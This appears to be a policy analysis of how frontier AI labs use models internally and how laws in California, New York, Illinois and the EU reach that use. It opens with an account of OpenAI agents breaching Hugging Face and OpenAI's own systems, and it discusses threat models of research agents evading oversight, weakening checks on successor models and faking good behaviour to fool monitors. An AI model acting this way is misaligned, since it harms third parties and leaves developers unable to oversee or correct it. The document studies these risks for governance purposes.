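| The following week | Researchers move chips from Astra to other models | 6 September |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. Hugging Face had not known which model was behind the agent when it announced the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

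Regardless of what OpenAI had to report to officials, the public heard about the models in July because they had harmed another company, which detected the attack and announced it. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, where outsiders could not have noticed. OpenAI might have disclosed that even if no other company had been harmed, but it could have chosen when.

Information also spread poorly inside OpenAI. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for handling it did not know about some of the warning signs, including some that another team had seen in late May. An outside reviewer who interviewed only senior staff in June would probably have heard nothing about these signs.

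OpenAI quickly came under pressure to give a fuller account. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, a co-author of *When AI Builds AI*, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates exclude both the signs in May and the company's response after 19 July. To judge whether OpenAI should have caught the problem sooner, outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI, which admits that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

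The incident led directly to the 20 July shutdown of the container service, which provides isolated computing environments where a model can run code during training. OpenAI restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, fell sharply while teams adapted.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the two-week pause was also a response to the incident. The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI planned to release, while some other research continued. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was delayed longer and was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

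OpenAI restricted Astra for a different reason. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety policy, and it began to require more secure research environments for the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats this finding as separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which a different model played the main part. The two problems overlapped in practice because OpenAI was already rebuilding its research environments when it decided that Astra needed more secure ones.

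### Where the chips went

OpenAI's September report shows how the company allocated compute across a set of reinforcement learning workloads, including experiments and training, after it restricted Astra. In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

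For a rise of 17.2 per cent to make up for most of a fall of 59.2 per cent, the other models must have had many more chips to begin with. If A is the number of chips that Astra-class models had before the restrictions and B is the number that other models had, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

This makes B about 2.9 times A, so Astra-class models had roughly a quarter of the chips. Setting the original total at 100 gives the following picture:

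| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI cut the compute for Astra, its most worrying model, by more than half, but total compute fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers told the company they had found other uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra.

Pausing one model can therefore keep it out of unsafe environments, but it is a poor way to slow a developer down. Managers will look for something else to run on the idle chips, and what researchers learn from other models may well help them improve the restricted one later. A serious attempt to slow research would have to limit total compute or something that all the models need. The shutdown of the container service cut off something they all needed, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply.

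The 85 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from one week at one company. Other models' workloads were still recovering from the July shutdown, so some of the 17.2 per cent rise might have happened without any restrictions on Astra. If half of it was recovery, researchers replaced only about 43 per cent of the lost Astra compute. The fall in Astra-class compute is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had used most of that compute between 20 July and 6 August to test its new safety and security measures, and the need for such tests may have been declining anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution.

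The same amount of compute can also be more useful on one model than on another. Researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra because they expected to learn most there, so an experiment on a weaker model may be a second choice. The restrictions could therefore have slowed OpenAI's research by more than 2 per cent, though the figures can't show by how much.

Monitoring, another of OpenAI's new safeguards, is harder to avoid by switching models. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about 17 per cent less of this work. Researchers can avoid monitoring only by using a model weaker than Sol, which means giving up more capability than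 moving from Astra to the next best model.

Substitution also makes a pause hard to verify from outside. Someone who tracked only total chip use or electricity consumption would probably have missed a 2 per cent change amid a week's normal variation. A company could announce a pause on its best model, keep its word, and still do nearly as much research as before. To detect this, outsiders would need a record of chip use for each model, and the public has the August figures only because OpenAI decided to release them.

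## Proposals for making internal use visible

Most outside checks on AI models still happen shortly before release, if they happen at all. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that this is too late. Car makers run crash tests before sale because a car mainly endangers the people who will use it, but an AI model can harm people who never use it, even before release. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or an agent could sabotage research without being told to. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers from misusing it but doesn't remove the risk of theft while the company keeps a copy.

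METR still wants tests before release, because customers can do harm too. It also asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to publish how they will make these decisions. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview partly met the first of these requests, though it covered only misaligned behaviour.

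### Two dangers that begin inside the company

Stix and colleagues made a similar case in April 2025, focusing on two dangers. One is that a system with goals its developers did not intend could shape its successors. In their example, a company gives an AI system the broad mission to improve AI R&D. Ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments among staff slow the system down. When it quietly gets around a rule and produces good results, its training rewards it, so it learns to seek more resources and less oversight. Because it also writes training code, it could weaken the checks on the next model or pass on its own goals.

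This danger requires heavy internal use, wide permissions and little checking. All three can continue after the model goes on sale, so the danger does not depend on a long delay before release. An early release might help a little, because outside users sometimes notice odd behaviour. But their copies have no access to the developer's training code, so they would rarely show the kind of behaviour that creates this danger.

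The other danger is that a few people could gain power without anyone noticing. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers using unrestricted access to their company's newest system for persuasion or cyberattacks, and in the extreme case against an elected government. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but AI agents could do much of their work. Outsiders might see no warning, because a company can improve its systems through better algorithms without building new data centres that others could notice.

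A release gap matters much more here, though the difference in ability matters more than the number of months. The group would have a smaller advantage if its rivals and the government could use an equally good model. It might keep some advantage after release if its internal version had fewer safeguards or far more compute. In 2026 the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, so no such group would have had a large lead, though faster research could change that.

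Stix and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that automated research raises this to nine times. A year's normal algorithmic progress would then take six months, so a six-month release gap would hide a full year of it. They describe the speedup as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a progress multiplier of 2, since a multiplier of 3 would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year.

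A rule that only shortened the delay between internal use and public release would therefore reduce the risk of secret power somewhat, but would do very little about a misaligned AI agent doing research. To address that second risk, outsiders need to know what agents do inside the company and who checks their work.

### Measuring how much of the research agents do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track. The data would come from experiments on the models, staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts. Three of the metrics relate directly to how far agents have taken over research, and each can be misleading.

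A company's **capital share** is its spending on R&D compute divided by its total R&D spending. If agents replace paid researchers, the share should rise. But suppose a company spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, which is close to the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill estimated for a leading developer. If it doubles its compute spending for a bigger training run, the share rises from 67 to 80 per cent, even if agents do no more research. If instead the price of compute halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 50 per cent, even if agents do just as much research.

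**Researchers' time.** Software could record how much of the day researchers spend on each activity. If they moved from writing code and running experiments to directing agents and reviewing their output, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation. But more time on review could also mean that the agents were making more mistakes, and less could mean either that they had become reliable or that people had stopped checking. The software would also miss any thinking that researchers do away from their screens.

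**Use of compute.** A rise in the ratio of compute running a company's own agents to compute serving its customers could mean that the agents are doing more research. But the ratio also rises if customers leave. If 10 per cent of a company's chips run its agents and 40 per cent serve customers, losing a quarter of customer demand moves the ratio from 1:4 to 1:3 without any change in research. New safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring can also raise the ratio if a company counts the compute they use as internal.

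Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because one can change without the others. A bigger training run, for example, would raise the capital share without making researchers spend more of their day directing agents.

Even a full set of metrics could give little warning. Chan and colleagues note that many metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that agents could take over most tasks without speeding up research much if people still had to do one essential part. Under Amdahl's law, agents that did 95 per cent of the work instantly could make research at most 20 times as fast. At 99 per cent the limit is 100 times, so a four-point rise in the metric could matter more than all the earlier increases combined.

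### What a developer could report

Charnock and colleagues take a more practical approach and list questions that developers should answer about their internally deployed models. The questions fall into four categories:

| Category | Example question | Main objection | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of internal inference runs on these models? | Rivals could learn the company's research strategy and speed up their own work | Publish a summary, and give exact figures in confidence |
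| Usage | How long do agents work without human direction? | The answer could reveal valuable working methods | Describe uses broadly in public, and share details with trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers, or the models themselves, could exploit the answer | Redact the public version, and send the rest through secure channels |
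| Governance | Who has access to the models? | The answer could expose poor internal controls | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

The reply on security is the most convincing. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could fix without first disclosing them publicly. An outsider with good access was more useful here than a published description would have been.

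Delaying public disclosure is a weaker answer to the worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell regulators immediately how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, and tell the public a little later. The public loses little from this when research moves slowly, but if algorithmic progress were three times as fast as usual, a three-month delay would hide nine months of progress at the usual pace.

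Racing is harder to deal with. If a company announced that it had moved much of its compute to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Confidential reports would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to notice and act on problems. Secrecy may also encourage racing, because a company that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume the worst. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk minimal overall, which seems plausible for broad summaries and less so for exact figures.

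They prefer regular reports to a section in the safety document that accompanies each release, because research continues between releases and some models never go on sale. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A fixed 90-day schedule alone would have had only a 47 per cent chance of producing a report in the 42 days when Mythos Preview was in wide internal use but still secret. But they have not settled what counts as a significant change, so each developer would have to decide for itself when it had made one.

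For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

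A company that answered only the questions on the short list would reveal roughly how far ahead its internal models were, but not how much of its research those models did. The list omits the questions about compute and about how long agents work alone, which matter most for judging whether progress is speeding up.

A developer could also give false answers. Charnock and colleagues think it would have little reason to, because regulators could later hold its published claims against it. This deterrent works only if someone eventually finds out the truth, which is a good argument for reviews like METR's. Making the reports compulsory also has a drawback. Some people with government experience told Toner and colleagues that AI companies were quite willing to share information informally, and strict legal duties could give the companies' lawyers more say over what they share.

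### Why experts read the same figures differently

Better figures may not produce agreement. For example, a company might report that the agents' share of its research tasks rose from 50 to 80 per cent in a year, while its algorithms improved no faster than before. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a plateau can each fit such a result into their view.

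The plateau and explosion views differ about the tasks that agents cannot yet do. Listing those tasks now and checking a year later which ones agents had taken over would help test both views. The plateau view would look weaker if agents had done most of the tasks that researchers had called out of reach, and the explosion view would look weaker if the same few tasks remained after several generations of models.

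Toner and colleagues suggest something similar, a ladder on which agents start with engineering, then conduct experiments, then propose ideas, and finally set the direction of research. The time they take to climb each rung gives some evidence of how long the next will take. But full automation requires the top rung, and there may be little data on that rung until shortly before agents reach it. The workshop's organisers knew of no tests for the two highest rungs. *TasteVal* and the shadow evaluations have since begun to test agents on proposing and choosing experiments, and their results differ greatly.

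One proposed measure, considered especially informative, is how much compute goes to experiments that agents designed compared with those that people designed. Managers have to give up other experiments to run an agent's idea, so their choices show how far they trust its judgement. The measure is still open to interpretation, because a company with plenty of spare chips might run mediocre ideas too.

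Workshop participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data and slow trial and error before it could run a factory or develop a drug. Two experts could therefore agree that a company's research was ten times as fast and still disagree about whether the public had much reason to worry that year.

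### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using one of its internal measurements to decide when AI developers should stop and wait. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm, which they also call the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

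Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Better predictions mean a lower score. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to a choice among about 2.1.

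Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

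Pachocki accepts that publishing the perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this trade-secret concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for sharing the figures to its own disadvantage. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

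Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it measures a model after the first stage of training and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149.

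Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,170 on the same text, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model then appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, while the first appears as far from it as GPT-4. Measuring loss per character would solve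 this problem if everyone used the same text.

A company could keep its own promise to stay within such limits, and its staff might report a breach, but rivals that did not know about its unreleased models would have no good way to check. A developer knows a model's loss once the first stage of training ends, which can be months before release, and it may never release the model at all. Customers usually get a later version and cannot see the probabilities they would need to calculate the loss themselves. A company that suspected a rival of secretly crossing the limit would have a strong reason to cross it too.

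A credible limit would therefore need at least a register of large training runs and an auditor who could test each model on text the developer had not seen. Developers can usually predict a model's final loss from smaller runs, so they could report in advance that a planned run would cross the limit. But a company just short of the limit could still improve its agents through reinforcement learning and use them for research, so the auditor would have to track that as well.

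*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Serving customers would mostly not count towards the limit, partly because outside access spreads information about what models can do. This would give companies a reason to sell their models instead of only using them internally. The limit would also depend on internal records, because outsiders cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments.

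### What an outsider can learn about Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount in 2026, so its disclosures are a good test of what outsiders can learn. An outsider might want to know whether internal use sped up the company's research and whether its best internal model is still ahead of the ones it sells.

The 105-day wait for a model as good as Mythos Preview and the heavy internal use of agents are both clear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives measures of how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations check such figures from inside the company.

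None of this would establish faster progress. Outsiders have to rely on METR's October assessment for that, and it is reasonable to conclude from it that internal use sped up Anthropic's research. The size of the speedup is much less certain, because METR's range is wide and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

There is no good estimate of how far AI companies' internal models are currently ahead of the ones they sell. Anthropic's December result on invariant subspaces suggests that the company again has a better model than it sells, but a proof does not show how much better.

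Publishing the redacted evidence would help, but perhaps less than hoped. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

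## Laws that reach models before release

Most of what the public learned about internal deployment in 2026 came from companies that chose to publish it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later. Regulators will learn more from these laws than the public will, but mostly about the risk of disasters rather than the pace of research.

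### What triggers a duty

A law can impose duties when a developer trains a model, when its staff use the model or when outsiders get access. The state laws use all three. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose wording closely follows California's, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, meaning makes it available to a third party. A "large" frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also provide a separate, confidential summary when it uses a model internally.

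Under California law, giving a few chosen partners access to a model counts as deployment, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 would therefore have required a public report, but the six weeks in which only Anthropic's staff used the model would not have.

The revenue test would exempt an independent start-up that trained a very capable agent, sold nothing and was funded by investors from providing a summary of its internal use. The exemption would apply even though all of the company's deployment was internal.

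The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Recital 112* of the Act explains that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training ends. Most other duties begin when the developer places the model on the market. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

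| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Is internal use named? | Yes | Yes | Not clearly in the Act, but the Code refers to it |
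| What they must assess | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The same | Systemic risk, including from the ability to automate AI R&D |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How soon | Internal-use summaries every three months by default, and incidents within 15 days | The same for summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | Model report when the model goes on the market, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
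| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each deployed model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

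The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other state laws, but it is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could compare a developer's account of its internal use with its records. How much that would reveal depends on how closely auditors examine internal use and how much of their findings they can share.

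### California's summaries of internal use

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a large developer to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of its models. Because the law asks only for a summary, the state may not see the full assessment.

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

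- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Faster research is not on this list. A developer whose agents had tripled the pace of its research could leave that out of its summary unless it thought the speed-up made one of these disasters more likely. A careful developer would probably think so, since faster research leaves less time to test each new model. But the state laws give a regulator no direct way to learn the progress multiplier, or even how much of the research is done by agents.

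A developer has to summarise "any" assessments it makes, so one that assesses less has less to report. It must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, so it cannot skip the work entirely, but it writes that framework itself. The California State Assembly (2025) noted in a committee analysis that the bill set no particular standards for disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

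A California developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing, while a New York developer needs the regulator's agreement.

The wording is broad in one respect, because it covers internal use of any frontier model, whether or not customers can buy it. It therefore avoids the main weakness of the exclusive definition of internal deployment.

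Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, criticise both state laws for not defining "extensive" internal use, which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company relies on the results. This is a problem for the rule that a developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", because a company could call months of heavy use a trial. But the duty to send summaries does not contain the word, so it covers even light internal use. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the gap when they describe "extensive" use as the threshold for regulation.

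### Whether EU law covers a model that nobody can buy

Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when a developer connects it to other components, such as tools and an interface. The Act applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". For a model, the Act refers only to placing it on the market.

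Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out how the Act could still reach a model that never goes on sale:

1. The developer gives its model access to code, chips and other tools, which turns it into an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU start using the system, so the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that its developer has built into such a system counts as placed on the market.
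4. The duties for models therefore apply.

Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which would almost certainly include the most capable research agents.

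A developer has a serious objection, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and an automated researcher does research and development. Under Pistillo's reading, the model counts as already on the market once the system is in use, so the exclusion no longer applies. This reading is reasonable, but it depends on a recital, which can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

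The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is narrow and should not cover an agent that helps a company build commercial models. Their reading fits the purpose of the Act, since a developer could otherwise avoid oversight by using its most dangerous system only internally. Still, Pistillo calls the whole question open.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location. If the agent ran in California and only American staff used it or its results, the developer could argue that nothing had happened in the Union. Pistillo notes that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used research the agent had produced elsewhere.

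### What the Code requires about building other models

Where the Code applies, it comes much closer than the state laws to addressing faster research. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires developers to send the AI Office a report on each covered model. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A developer that answered honestly would reveal whether an agent was writing training code, generating data or testing its own successor.

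Measure 7.3 requires the developer to outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If several developers submitted such reports, the AI Office could see automated research spreading through the industry before the resulting products went on sale.

However, neither measure requires numbers. A developer could write that it uses a model "for research engineering and evaluation" whether agents did 5 or 80 per cent of the work. Measure 7.1 also concerns what the reported model has been used for, not which other models helped to build it. If a private agent does most of the work on a successor that the company then sells in Europe, the successor's report might mention the agent only briefly. The AI Office would get a proper account only if the agent had its own report, and it is unclear whether the Act covers the agent.

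### One agent under four laws

Suppose a large developer with offices in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland starts using a new agent for AI research on 1 February 2027. Staff in all four places use it until the company retires it at the end of June. The company never sells the agent and has no serious incident. It has signed the Code and sends the states its summaries at the end of each quarter.

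| Who | What they would learn about the agent | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment the company made of catastrophic risk from internal use | End of March and end of June |
| New York's new office | The same summary | End of March and end of June |
| European AI Office, if internal use counts as placing on the market | A model report, including the agent's use in developing other models | Around 1 February |
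| European AI Office, if it does not | The company's general safety framework, but no report on the agent | No fixed date |
| Illinois | Whatever an audit of the company's past records revealed | 2028 |
| The public | Nothing specific | No date |

California and New York would receive at least one summary during a five-month deployment, and about two thirds of the time they would receive two, because summaries are due every three months. But the first could arrive almost three months after the agent started work, and it might not name the agent or describe what it does. In a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, the company could have replaced the agent by then.

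New York's registration rule would add little here because it does not require large developers to list their models. They must file a statement naming their owners, offices and contacts, and renew it at least every two years.

What the AI Office learns about the agent depends almost entirely on how lawyers read the Act. It could receive the best report of all, on about the day the work began, or learn nothing. The Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But officials would first need a reason to suspect that the agent existed.

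Both state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly, so an accident would change little unless it was very serious. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which occurred during a test of hacking ability and injured nobody, might not qualify.

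### What companies have filed and published

California's law has been in force for 11 months. A large developer that kept to the default schedule should have sent three summaries by the end of September 2026, with a fourth due around the end of the year. The public cannot read them, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. New York opened registration for developers in the autumn but does not yet require them to send summaries.

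Some of the public documents are more useful than the law requires, and others are less useful. Anthropic published reports on the risks of its models in February and August 2026. Pistillo notes that Meta's framework defines internal deployment as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". If Meta used that definition to decide what to assess, it could overlook agents that it both uses internally and sells.

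Pistillo also cites METR's finding from early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. A three-month reporting cycle is longer than that lead, so a summary may often reach the regulator after customers already have a model as good. The summaries would then be most useful for models that a company held back for much longer or never released.

### Filling in the summaries

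Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, try to supply the detail that the laws leave out. Their guide, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes one report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It covers two threats, an AI model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer would give evidence on three points:

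- **Means:** whether the model or person is able to cause serious harm without detection.
- **Motive:** whether they are inclined to.
- **Opportunity:** whether permissions and monitoring would let them.

A developer might argue, for example, that its agent is too weak to sabotage a training run. Delaney and colleagues expect such arguments to fail as models improve. Evidence about whether an agent has the opportunity for sabotage lasts longer if the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues think safety will eventually depend mostly on the agent's motives, which are the hardest to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

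Several of the proposed figures would help an outsider judge the pace of research. They include the compute used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and the company's spending on research agents compared with researchers' salaries. None of the three legal frameworks requires these figures.

Under the guide, a developer would also send a new report within 14 days if a model's means, motive or opportunity had increased enough to undermine its last safety case. Smaller changes could wait for the quarterly report. In the five-month example, regulators would hear about the agent by mid-February instead of the end of March.

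Delaney and colleagues would let a developer justify internal use by showing that it adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This part of their guide is less convincing. It avoids blaming one company for dangers that exist anyway, but the standard gets looser whenever any company releases a riskier model, so every developer could pass it while the total danger rose.

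Kwon and Casper are more worried about changes between reports. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and adds tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. The EU's rules are somewhat better because they require an updated report after a major change in capability, though the company still judges which changes are major.

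They suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as work the company relies on, or on whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. This would identify the right systems, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the total compute used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless customer-service tool and miss a dangerous agent that ran only briefly. A combination seems best. Regulators could use the compute threshold to choose which systems to examine, then use the companies' descriptions to work out what those systems do.

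Neither approach solves the problem of verification. Kwon and Casper point out that state regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, station inspectors at power plants. Illinois's audits are a step toward that kind of outside checking. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a problem, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. RAISE has no such protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

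### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private, since compulsory reports, like voluntary disclosure, could expose trade secrets and weaken security. Delaney and colleagues would put the material on employee misuse in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. Companies that hire people to try to break into their systems rarely publish the results, for much the same reason.

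Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that expects to publish its findings might avoid examining its own practices too closely. This worry is especially relevant to a law that covers "any assessment" a company makes.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed the following March brought it closer to California's law. They did not make the summaries of internal use much more specific, but they gave New York's regulator the power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The regulator could use this power to require figures like those in the IAPS guide without a new law.

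These arguments justify keeping details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle valuable secrets. The harder problem is that a state emergency office or a financial regulator may not have enough technical staff to notice when a short, confidential summary omits something important, and outsiders who never see the summary can't point out the omission.

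### Federal law

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the bill's main sanction for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, which it defines as releasing the model outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company that kept its model internal would face no effective enforcement, and the department might not even know which companies to ask.

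The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul and the governor of Illinois signed their states' laws after Trump signed the order.

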